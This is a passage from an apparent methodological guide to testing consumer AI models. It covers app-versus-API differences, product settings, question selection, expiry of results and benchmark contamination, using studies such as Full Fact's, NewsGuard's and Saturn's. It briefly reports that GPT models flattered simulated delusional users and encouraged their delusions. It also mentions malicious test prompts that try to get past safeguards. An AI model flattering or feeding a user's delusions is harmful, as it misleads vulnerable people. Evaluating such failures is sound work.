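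For everyday assistants, a tester can grade each wrong answer by the harm it could do and publish the number of serious errors separately. But serious errors may be rare. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 500 questions, a 40-question test has a 92% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, the tester would have to mark about 1,500 answers. It takes less work to ask many questions on topics where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicines and electrical repairs. Those results should go in a separate table, because adding them to the general error rate would make every assistant look worse or better than it is in ordinary use.

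## Choosing which product and version to test

"ChatGPT" refers to a range of products. A free user, a subscriber who pays for the strongest model and a program connected through the API may all get different answers to the same question. The kind of product also matters. Huo reported that in the foreign propaganda test by NPR and NewsGuard, the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

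A tester has to choose one set-up, use it for every question and record it. This involves nine decisions, and either option usually has some advantage.

| What to fix | One choice | The other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Route | App: it's what people use | API: cheaper and easier to repeat |
| Plan | Free: anyone can get it | Paid: shows what the money buys |
| Model version | The default: what most users get | A named version: others can check it later |
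| Web search | On: needed for anything recent | Off: answers don't depend on that day's web pages |
| Reasoning effort | The default: ordinary use | High: closer to the product's best |
| Memory | Off: every test starts from the same point | On: closer to a regular user's experience |
| Country | One: a single set of right answers | Several: shows whether an assistant mixes up their rules |
| Language | One: less marking | Several: shows who gets worse service |
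| Date | A few days: products hardly change meanwhile | Many weeks: shows how answers change |

For a public ranking, it is normally best to test the app with its default settings, on a new account with no memory, from the readers' own country. Paid plans can have separate rows in the table, and the plans should be comparable across companies. In a Stanford University study described below, the researchers declined to compare the companies because they had business accounts for ChatGPT but personal subscriptions for Claude and Gemini.

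The exact version is the hardest item to record, because an app may show only a general name. The tester can note that name, the plan and the time, and keep screenshots. An API gives more detail, and a version name with a date in it, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", should refer to one fixed version. But a name ending in "latest" refers to whichever version the company is offering that day, so a test that uses it may be no easier to repeat than a test of the app.

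### How far the app and the API differ

Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). They tested seven models or modes on questions from nine benchmarks, asking each question five times. To make the comparison fair, they turned off memory and web search (Gemini's search could not be turned off, so they instructed it not to search). They also opened a new chat for every question and sent the question through both routes within seconds of each other.

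The API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than the apps' answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. A good part of that difference came from one benchmark, which tests whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. The gap was about 12 points on that benchmark and averaged about 2.4 on the other eight. The API was also a little more consistent: two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the apps.

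For a ranking, the order matters more than the average. The correlation between the API order and the app order was 0.52, where 1 means the order was identical. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with scores from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where scores ranged from about 92% to 96%. Some of the change in order on MMLU may be due to chance, since the scores were so close. An API test can apparently be used to distinguish a strong product from a weak one, but it's a poor guide to the order of the top few.

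To imitate the apps through the API, Wang and colleagues added the apps' standing instructions, as far as these were publicly known, but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they measure the size of each gap regardless of which route did better, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.) Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers couldn't rule out that the companies were running slightly different models in their apps.

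Testers also can't correct for the difference between the API and the app by subtracting a fixed number of points from every API score. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with two ChatGPT models in which a simulated user showed signs of delusion or believed in conspiracies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging the delusion, through the API as in the app. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which behaved worse in the app. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, but its results suggest that a standard correction would be unwise.

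An assistant's app and API can also draw on different sources. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of shopping advice, found that ChatGPT's app relied mostly on editorial and product-review sites, while its API leaned more towards manufacturers and brands. An API test of "which vacuum cleaner should I buy?" could therefore grade advice that no app user would get.

### Full Fact's trial

In February 2026 Full Fact began testing AI models on claims it was about to debunk. For each claim, its reporters wrote a neutral question of the sort a reader might ask and sent it by API to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, just before publishing the fact check and again afterwards. In August the charity reported 39 "major AI errors" from the first five months. For example, several models had said that an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window was real.

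The number 39 needs some care. It matches the number of entries in Full Fact's published list, 33 from before the fact checks appeared and 6 from after, and many entries name more than one model. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers in the first group:

| Model | Wrong answers listed before the fact check |
|---|---|
| Grok | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
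| ChatGPT | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

None of these is an error rate, since the article doesn't give the number of questions Full Fact asked. Grok did terribly if there were 50 questions, but rather well on some hard material if there were 500.

OpenAI objected that testing through the API doesn't reflect the typical ChatGPT experience. It also said it mattered that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. Google said that Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel", and that when Google retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the responses consistently debunked them.

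Of the 28 wrong Gemini answers, 21 came from the two older models, which supports Google's point about the versions. But the other 7 came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, part of what Full Fact described as Google's most recent generation.

Google's retest is weaker evidence than it sounds because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company about the results, when the fact checks were already online for a search to find. Full Fact had already seen how much that helps, since every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right once the article was out. To show that the website does better on fresh claims, Google would have to test it on claims that nobody has checked yet.

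OpenAI's point about links may well explain some of the errors. Asked about an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan, one model identified it as the back of a bus and another as a car boot sale. Those look like guesses by models that couldn't open the picture. If so, they show that the models didn't admit they couldn't see it, but are poor evidence of how well the models recognise fakes. People also paste links into the apps, so the same test is worth running there.

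Full Fact used the API because it couldn't tell which versions people were getting in the apps. That is a real difficulty, but a tester can assess the apps without knowing the version, just as a consumer body can test a washing machine without knowing who made the motor. The trial is good evidence that well-known models sometimes wrongly identify fakes as genuine in the first hours of a news story, but its results can't be used to rank the ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini apps.

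### The voting-information test

A similar argument followed a much larger test before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test from the consultancy Dewey Square Group, which put common voter questions to seven AI products. The researchers took the wording of the questions from Google's search suggestions. Gardner (2026) counted more than 150,000 answers by late October, covering 63 close races, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

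In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Gardner's announcement doesn't give the number of answers used to calculate each of those rates.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface (API) (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The non-profit said it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the web and found them similar.

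Anthropic's objection is a reasonable one to raise. The test's headline finding was that the choice of platform matters more than the choice of question, which is a claim about products. And the products did have something the API may have lacked: according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on its website. But that update concerned requests for voting advice, and it isn't obvious how it would correct a registration deadline. The gap between Claude and ChatGPT was also about 23 points, far more than the 3.4 points that Wang and colleagues found between routes, and in their study it was the API that did better. (They had search turned off, though, so a difference in search could have a larger effect.)

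The non-profit's comparison is the right kind of response, but its strength depends on how many answers it covered. Suppose Claude's true error rate was 33% through the API and 20% on the web. With 30 answers from each, the 13-point difference would have a standard error of about 11 points, and the two routes could easily look "comparable". With 300 from each, the standard error would be under 4 points, and the difference would be hard to miss. Without those numbers, an internal comparison makes Anthropic's explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

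### Asking through both routes

The objection "that's not our product" is valid when the published claim is about the product, the app has something relevant that the API test lacked, and the missing part could plausibly change the marks. It is not valid if the published claim is only that "this model, reached in this way, got 30% wrong", or if the tester has already checked the app.

That check needn't cover the whole test. Say a tester has 1,000 questions and can afford to type only 200 of them into the app. They should pick the 200 at random, send them by both routes on the same day, and mix the answers together so that the markers can't tell which is which. Then the questions that matter are the ones on which the two routes disagree. If 14 are wrong only through the API and 6 are wrong only in the app, then

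gap = (14 − 6) ÷ 200 = 4 percentage points

standard error = √(14 + 6) ÷ 200 ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The true gap is probably between 0 and 8 points. A gap of that size wouldn't overturn a 23-point lead, but confirming a 5-point lead would require a full test in the apps. Each assistant needs its own check because the gap varies between assistants.

Wang and colleagues have released a tool for automating the app. They limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services, and they warn that a company's terms of use may forbid automated access. A tester with a few hundred questions can avoid the problem by having people type them in.

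### The effect of the set-up

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified the score. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%.

Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The standard set-up allows a comparison, while the adapted one shows what the model can do with the right support. Putting Astra's 100% and Claude's 79% in one column would be a mistake. Testing the apps avoids this problem, because each company has already built the set-up it thinks best and gives it to all its customers.

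Within an app, the reasoning mode can change a score noticeably. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.3% on the factual knowledge test in the app's "Fast" mode and 61.5% in its "Thinking" mode. With the supposedly matching API settings, it scored 63.1% and 63.2%, so someone who tested only the API would have concluded that the mode made no difference.

Web search matters most for recent facts. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) points out that a model's training ends well before polling day, so anything current about a race must come from web pages it finds. Testing a model on such questions with search off measures little more than when its training ended. For questions whose answers haven't changed in years, search matters less, and turning it off makes the test easier to repeat.

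#### Memory and language

Memory is harder to settle because every user's history is different. Researchers at Princeton University had 160 ChatGPT users ask election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, who weren't told which setting was used, then rated each answer's political slant on a seven-point scale. The preliminary results, in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), show that memory moved answers towards the user's party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small but statistically significant effect.

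Asking twice in each setting is a good idea for other testers too. Two answers from the same account will differ anyway, so the researchers measured how much more answers differed between memory on and memory off than within the same setting. The same method works for search or reasoning effort. The study measured slant, not correctness, so it doesn't show that memory makes answers less accurate. For now, it seems reasonable to rank assistants with memory off and say so.

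Turning memory off doesn't make the user anonymous, though. The Princeton researchers note that a model often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location. Testers can avoid most of this problem by creating new accounts with neutral names and using them from the right country.

Language can change the service more than any of these. In the voting test, questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An English-only ranking would not have shown this difference.

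### Products that change during the test

A test's results can go out of date within weeks, even if the test records every setting. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint (the address software uses to reach a particular model) twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Both ChatGPT endpoints in their study had names ending in "latest".

One way to catch such changes is to keep asking, as Full Fact did with its 22 daily questions over ten weeks. The results came out in October 2026 as the first report of its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, and staff marked the answers by hand. (There were five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026).) They used five criteria:

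- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
- transparency: whether the answer cites good sources, expresses uncertainty and separates fact from opinion
- timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the model recognises when it may not be
- consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question is put differently
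- civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic matters are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

None of the answers repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Outdated information was a more common problem than the few inconsistencies mentioned earlier. Models presented old information as current or failed to reflect a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

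Asking the same question every day can separate causes that look identical in a single test. An answer that is wrong on Sunday, right on Monday and wrong again on Tuesday is probably random variation. If the answer changes once and stays changed, probably either the company has updated something or a new web page has appeared. If the correct answer itself changes, such as when a benefit goes up in April, the tester can count how many days each assistant takes to give the new answer, which is useful information for people claiming that benefit.

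A daily panel covers a narrower range of questions. Five models answering 22 questions every day for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, but to only 22 questions. The panel works best alongside a larger test, as a warning that the larger test needs repeating.

### What an old result is still good for

Academic publishing also adds a long delay. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit in the medical journal BMJ Open. In February 2025, the researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions in each of five areas of health, which produced 250 answers. Experts rated 49.6% of them problematic, and 19.6% highly so. The paper appeared in 2026. That June, 16 months after the test, the Irish Times reported the results in the present tense, under the headline *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*

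Readers can't answer that question from the 49.6% figure, because the companies had replaced their models in the meantime. The figure was also never an estimate for ordinary use. The researchers deliberately wrote questions that pushed the chatbots towards bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The rankings are also out of date, and even in the original test overall quality didn't differ significantly between the five chatbots, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would explain.

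Other findings from the audit have probably lasted better. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, and 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions. These patterns may depend on how much good material exists on a subject and how much freedom a question leaves, which change more slowly than the products, but they are worth retesting before anyone relies on them. A tester could also put the same 50 questions to today's assistants and compare the answers with the old ones to measure how much has changed.

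### When a result expires

A ranking should carry an expiry date, fixed before publication. A workable rule is to treat a score as current until the first of these happens:

1. The company replaces the model behind the tested product, or announces a change to its search, its instructions or its plans that could affect the answers.
2. The correct answers change for more than a few of the questions, as they do at the start of a tax year.
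3. Two months pass without a recheck.

The choice of two months is a judgment based on how quickly results have changed in the past. The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues saw happened within that time, and results in NewsGuard's monthly audits of false news claims moved by 15 points in a single month.

A recheck can be as small as asking the assistant 100 of the original questions again, with the same settings and marking rules, and counting the answers that have changed. Suppose 12 have gone from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. The score has fallen by 9 points, with a standard error of √(12 + 3), or about 4 points. A fall of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance, so the old score expires and the assistant needs a full new test. If 8 answers had changed one way and 7 the other, the tester could keep the old score valid for another two months.

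The tester should keep expired scores online, with their dates, in a separate table. If only one assistant's score expires, the tester should remove that assistant from the ranking until there are new results for it, because a difference between ChatGPT's score from March and Gemini's from November may reflect the test dates as well as the products.

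## Choosing questions that stand for real use

After choosing a product, the tester has to choose the questions, because an error rate can vary greatly from one set of questions to another. In February 2026 researchers asked six chatbots about the day's BBC News stories. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that four leading chatbots got 88% to 96% of ordinary questions right. When the researchers slipped one small false detail into each question, such as a statement attributed to the wrong person, the same four got between 19% and 70% right.

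People misremember names and details, so some real questions contain false premises, but the study doesn't show how many. Suppose two chatbots each get 92% of ordinary questions right, but one gets 70% of questions with false premises right and the other gets 19%. Their overall scores would be about 91% and 88% if 5% of questions had false premises, but 81% and 56% if half did.

### Three ways to get questions

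A tester can sample what people really ask, write questions that seem typical, or pick questions that assistants are likely to get wrong.

| Questions | What the error rate supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from real use | An everyday error rate for those users | Hard to get, and often hard to mark |
| Written to be typical | A rough guide to everyday use | The writer may be wrong about what is typical |
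| Picked as likely to fail | A stress test of a known weakness | Gives no idea how often users meet that weakness |

Sampling requires a record of what a defined group of people asked. AI companies have such records but have good privacy reasons not to share them. An independent tester could recruit a few hundred volunteers who agree to share a month of questions, remove the personal details, and select questions at random. Volunteers will probably hold back their most embarrassing questions about health or debt, so this sample would also be imperfect. Arena's prompts are real too, but they come from people who visit a website to compare AI models.

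The tester also has to keep questions that are vague or have no single right answer. People often ask such questions, and removing them would probably make the test easier than real use.

A random sample may include very few questions on an important subject. If 2% of questions concern medicines, a sample of 500 will have about ten. The tester can instead mark 100 questions on each subject and weight the results by how often people ask about it:

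everyday error rate = sum over subjects of (share of questions × error rate on that subject)

Typical questions are much easier to produce. The money test discussed in Which?'s *Can AI replace financial advice?* used 15 common ones, such as how to get a council tax reduction and how many Isas (tax-free savings accounts) a person can invest in. Which? reported that Google objected that 15 queries weren't representative. That objection confuses the number of questions with how they were chosen. Fifteen questions drawn at random from real use would be representative, though the score would be very imprecise. Using thousands of questions would make the score more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect real use if they were the wrong kind.

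Testers can also write questions from source documents. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the BBC test, describes generating 25 five-option multiple-choice questions a day for each of six regions. The questions asked for details such as exact figures, places and times. This makes marking easy, but the questions reflect what journalists wrote rather than what readers wanted to know. When the chatbots had to answer without the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, though the order of the models stayed the same.

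Picking questions that AI assistants are likely to get wrong, as Google did for Humanity's First Exam, is a good way to find faults. But reporting the result as an everyday error rate is misleading.

### NewsGuard's audit of August 2025

NewsGuard keeps a catalogue of false claims that are spreading online. For each audit it takes ten of them, on subjects such as politics, health and international affairs, and writes three prompts about each. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the prompts:

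- neutral: asks about the claim without favouring either answer
- leading: assumes that the claim is true and asks for more details
- malicious: tries to get the assistant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading its safeguards

That makes 30 prompts per assistant, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. In August 2025, Claude gave three wrong answers (10%), Gemini five (17%), ChatGPT twelve (40%), and Inflection's assistant Pi, which scored worst, seventeen (57%). The two-answer gap between first and second place is far too small to rank one above the other. Each claim also has three prompts, and an assistant that finds a bad web page about a claim may fail all three. Claude's three wrong answers could, in principle, all concern one claim.

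#### How NewsGuard scores the answers

NewsGuard's analysts put each answer into one of three groups. A "debunk" refutes the false claim. A "non-response" neither refutes nor repeats it, for example because the assistant declines to answer. "Misinformation" repeats the claim, either as fact or with only a warning. The "fail rate" is the combined share of misinformation and non-responses.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the August audits of 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the other two figures from 100% gives the debunk rates below.

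| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 18% | 35% |
| Non-response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunk | 51% | 65% |

The assistants repeated false claims in response to 35% of prompts, up from 18%, but they also debunked more claims than before. NewsGuard (2025) announced that the "average fail rate" had doubled, although the rate had fallen from 49% to 35% by its own broader definition, which also counts non-answers. Among the prompts that the assistants answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to AI companies making their chatbots decline less often and giving them access to the web.

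If an assistant simply refuses a malicious prompt, such as a request to write a fake news story, the published rules seem to count that as a non-response and therefore a failure, though most people would call it the right thing to do. This can't have affected the August 2025 scores, because there were no non-responses that month.

#### Why NewsGuard withheld the names

For a year, NewsGuard published only averages. The company argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that all the chatbots shared the same flaws, and that naming a "worst offender" would distract from an industry-wide problem. Its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said anonymity was also a way to encourage AI companies to cooperate.

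In September 2025 NewsGuard named the assistants, saying that the stakes had grown and that a year of audits had made its data on each company robust enough. Twelve monthly audits would give about 360 prompts per assistant, a decent basis for comparison. But the scores that news sites turned into rankings came only from the August audit, which used 30 prompts per assistant.

#### What "one in three" refers to

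Desmarais reported the audit under a headline claiming that one in three AI answers are false. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, gives the rates but does not describe the prompts.

Every prompt in the audit concerned a false claim, and two-thirds of the prompts either assumed the claim was true or were attempts to spread it. If 1% of someone's questions touch on such a claim, and the assistant repeats it 35% of the time, that adds about a third of a percentage point to the assistant's error rate in that person's everyday use. The audit did not test questions like the other 99%.

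Even for questions about false claims, the average can be misleading. Suppose an assistant fails on 10% of neutral prompts, 40% of leading prompts and 70% of malicious prompts. If the test has equal numbers of each, the assistant's overall failure rate is 40%, but someone who asked only neutral questions would get a bad answer just 10% of the time.

NewsGuard calls the leading and malicious prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some users want their beliefs confirmed and some propagandists use chatbots to write false stories. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but not to give each kind a third of the weight in a score for ordinary users, few of whom are propagandists. Separate scores for the three kinds of prompt would solve this.

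### NewsGuard's audits in 2026

NewsGuard now also publishes quarterly audits. In January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In May, NewsGuard tested the same eleven on ten claims, but readers have to fill in a form to get that report.

The difficulty of the claims varies a lot with the news, so the fall from 35% to about 28% doesn't show that the assistants improved. The June 2025 audit, which had a 40% fail rate, included claims about the Israel–Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. NewsGuard (2025) noted that false claims can spread widely during such fast-moving events before accurate reporting appears. Reusing old claims wouldn't give a fair comparison either, because the assistants can find fact checks published since.

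One way around this is to give another kind of tool the same test at the same time. NPR did this in July 2026, when it worked with NewsGuard on the foreign propaganda test that Huo reported. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran, and used no malicious prompts. NewsGuard staff typed the 30 questions into six chatbots, all with web access, and NPR put the same questions to four search engines.

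The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR's criteria were fairly strict, requiring an answer to open with a direct and accurate response, analyse the claim correctly at some point and reach the right conclusion. NPR labelled mixed answers "muddled" and counted them as failures. Meta AI, for instance, treated a made-up story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as the work of a real French magazine, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

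NPR counted only complete failures when comparing the chatbots with search engines. A search engine failed if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. This comparison is more useful than the chatbots' failure rate alone, because many people would otherwise have used a search engine.

The AI summaries above search results are harder to compare. Google showed one for 27 of the 30 questions, while Microsoft's Bing showed one for fewer than half. Bing's poor result is therefore based on at most 14 summaries, and on a different set of questions from Google's.

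NPR presented its results as a test of foreign propaganda, and it asked the right questions for that. Google objected that such queries are "rare" and don't represent normal use. They probably are rare, and the objection would be serious if NPR had presented its results as an everyday error rate.

### The Tow Center's citation test

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on a much narrower task, described in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). The researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results for all 200 excerpts.

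Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94% (188 of 200).

Those figures include some partly right answers, because an answer counted as fully correct only if it gave the right article, publisher and web address. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, or 67%, but The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of completely wrong answers at 57%. The difference is presumably answers with some correct details. Dead links may explain much of Grok 3's score, since 154 of its citations led to error pages, sometimes after it had identified the right article.

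The task matters to publishers, who want credit and visitors, and to anyone trying to trace a quotation. The researchers acknowledged that most people don't use an assistant this way. They also asked each question only once and warned against extending their findings to all models or news organisations.

News coverage left out some of these limits. In Nolan (2025), *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, the full headline included "when they cite sources", but the photo caption referred only to "an accuracy issue". In May 2026, The Next Web cited the figures in arguing that chatbots weren't ready to brief voters, and added that the numbers had "not improved".

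Its evidence for that came from a different study, which asked different questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that nearly 36% of the answers on elections contained at least one factual error. This finding gives voters a better reason to be careful than the citation test does, but it can't show whether the tools have become better at citing articles.

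In the BBC test, by contrast, Grok 4 answered 95% of the questions correctly, a year after Grok 3 had failed 94% of the Tow Center's questions. Part of the difference may come from the newer model, but the BBC's task of choosing one of five answers was also far easier than the Tow Center's task of finding an article's exact address.

### The financial-questions study of September 2026

The finding that AI models get 57% of financial questions wrong comes from Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. For *Artificial Authority* (2026), Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, on subjects including debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. It asked each question five times and left one retired model out of the 57% figure.

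Saturn doesn't explain in its public summary how it chose the questions, and readers must give a name, an email address and a company to get the full report. The best clue is the description of the difficulty levels in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). Easy questions covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, while hard ones had several parts, with interacting tax rules and precise figures. On average the models passed 54% of the easy questions and 12% of the hard ones. With the same models and marking, Saturn could have reported any failure rate from 46% to 88% by changing the share of hard questions.

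The marking was also strict. A model passed only if its answer included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Omissions caused 55.5% of the failures, or about 32% of all answers, while about 25% of all answers failed for other reasons. Made-up rules caused 6.1% of the failures, or roughly 3.5% of all answers.

Some failures were serious. Models advised people in debt to pay off their highest-interest loans before paying rent and council tax, which could get someone evicted. Even so, "57% of answers didn't meet our standard" would have been a more accurate headline than "wrong 57% of the time".

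Saturn has an interest in the result. In July, Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported that the company would launch a new product for advice firms in September, the month the study came out. Its customers compete with free chatbots, and its chief executive used the findings to call for regulation of AI. This interest doesn't make the scores wrong, and Saturn disclosed much more about its test than Relum did, but readers have reason to want to see how the company chose the questions.

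Other questions can lead to the opposite conclusion. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes MIT research on the overall direction of AI advice. The AI encouraged people to save more, spread their investments and take less risk as they got older, though it often failed to adjust its advice properly when someone lost a job. An assistant could give sensible general advice like this and still fail Saturn's questions about exact tax rules.

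### How the mix of questions can reverse an order

The share of hard questions in a test can also decide which assistant wins. Saturn's results for individual models, reported in Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*, are slight evidence of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second to last overall, so Gemini 3.5 Flash must have done better. But Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 99% of the time on the hard questions, apparently one of the two worst results.

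An invented example shows how this works. Assistant A is right on 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, while assistant B is right on 90% and 70%. If h is the share of hard questions in the test, then

A's score = 95 − 45h

B's score = 90 − 20h

The scores are equal when 25h = 5, so h = 0.2.

| Share of hard questions | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 88% |
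| 20% | 86% | 86% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 84% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 80% |

A leads when hard questions make up less than a fifth of the test, and B leads when they make up more. Asking more questions wouldn't correct the wrong mix. Even with 10,000 questions, the wrong assistant would still come first, and the smaller margin of error would make that result look more certain.

The tester should decide which questions are hard before seeing any answers, using features of the question such as the number of rules involved. Otherwise the tester may end up labelling questions hard because the assistants got them wrong. If nobody knows what share of people's questions are hard, the tester can publish separate scores for easy and hard questions, along with the share of hard questions at which the assistants' ranking changes. If that share is one in five, readers need only judge whether more than a fifth of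 their own questions are hard.

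## Keeping test questions out of training data

A test question loses much of its value once a model has seen it with its answer. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which includes published tests. Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers reach a model, through training or live web search, and the score overstates the model's ability as a result.

### How answers reach a model

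Suppose a tester asks how many days a landlord in England has to protect a tenant's deposit (the answer is 30). The test itself could help an assistant in several ways:

- The training text contains the question. Even without the answer, the developer or the model may have worked one out.
- The training text contains the tester's answer, which the model can simply repeat.
- The model has practised on near copies, such as "My landlord took my deposit five weeks ago. Is he late?"
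- The assistant searches the web during the test and finds the tester's published answers.

An assistant that learned the 30-day rule from official guidance, or looked it up there, has done what a tenant wants. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that prior access counts as contamination only if it lets a system reach its score without using the ability the test is meant to measure. A test of everyday reliability is therefore less vulnerable than a test of reasoning, because knowing public facts is part of being reliable. But an assistant that has memorised the answers to a tester's 200 questions may still get other questions wrong.

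Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which defence it gets past. Keeping the questions secret keeps them out of training data, but a model can still learn the documents the tester wrote them from, practise on questions that follow the same pattern, or find answers during the test. The categories are hard to apply, though. When two outside coders used them on published evaluation documents, their median agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

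### Tuning a model to a known test

A developer can also raise a model's score without seeing any test questions, by writing thousands of similar ones for it to practice on or by training it to answer in the format graders reward. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for when the actual test questions enter the training data. Training on Arena's vote data can have a similar effect to benchmaxxing.

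New secret questions will expose a model that has memorised the old ones, but a model tuned to that type of question will do well on the new ones too. To detect tuning, a tester has to change what the questions require. The benchmark MaxxBench does this by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. In a rerun reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led on both, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

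Near copies of test questions can be hard to classify as either contamination or tuning. A reasonable rule is that a practice item is contamination if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, and tuning if it only covers the same subject. Tuning does less harm in a broad test of everyday questions, because a company that trains its assistant on thousands of varied tenancy questions has probably made it better at tenancy law.

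### Comparing old questions with new ones

GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems from 2021, was for years a standard test of reasoning. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without any help from AI. A model that had memorised the old problems should do worse on the new ones.

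The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. The researchers matched the sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also showed people four old problems and one new one, and asked which was new. People were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

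The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, and nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did worse on them. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. The researchers thought this was probably because strong models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral's largest model showed no loss although its smaller ones did, and the company seems unlikely to have kept the test questions out of only one model's training data. Even models that had apparently memorised problems could do some maths. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new set.

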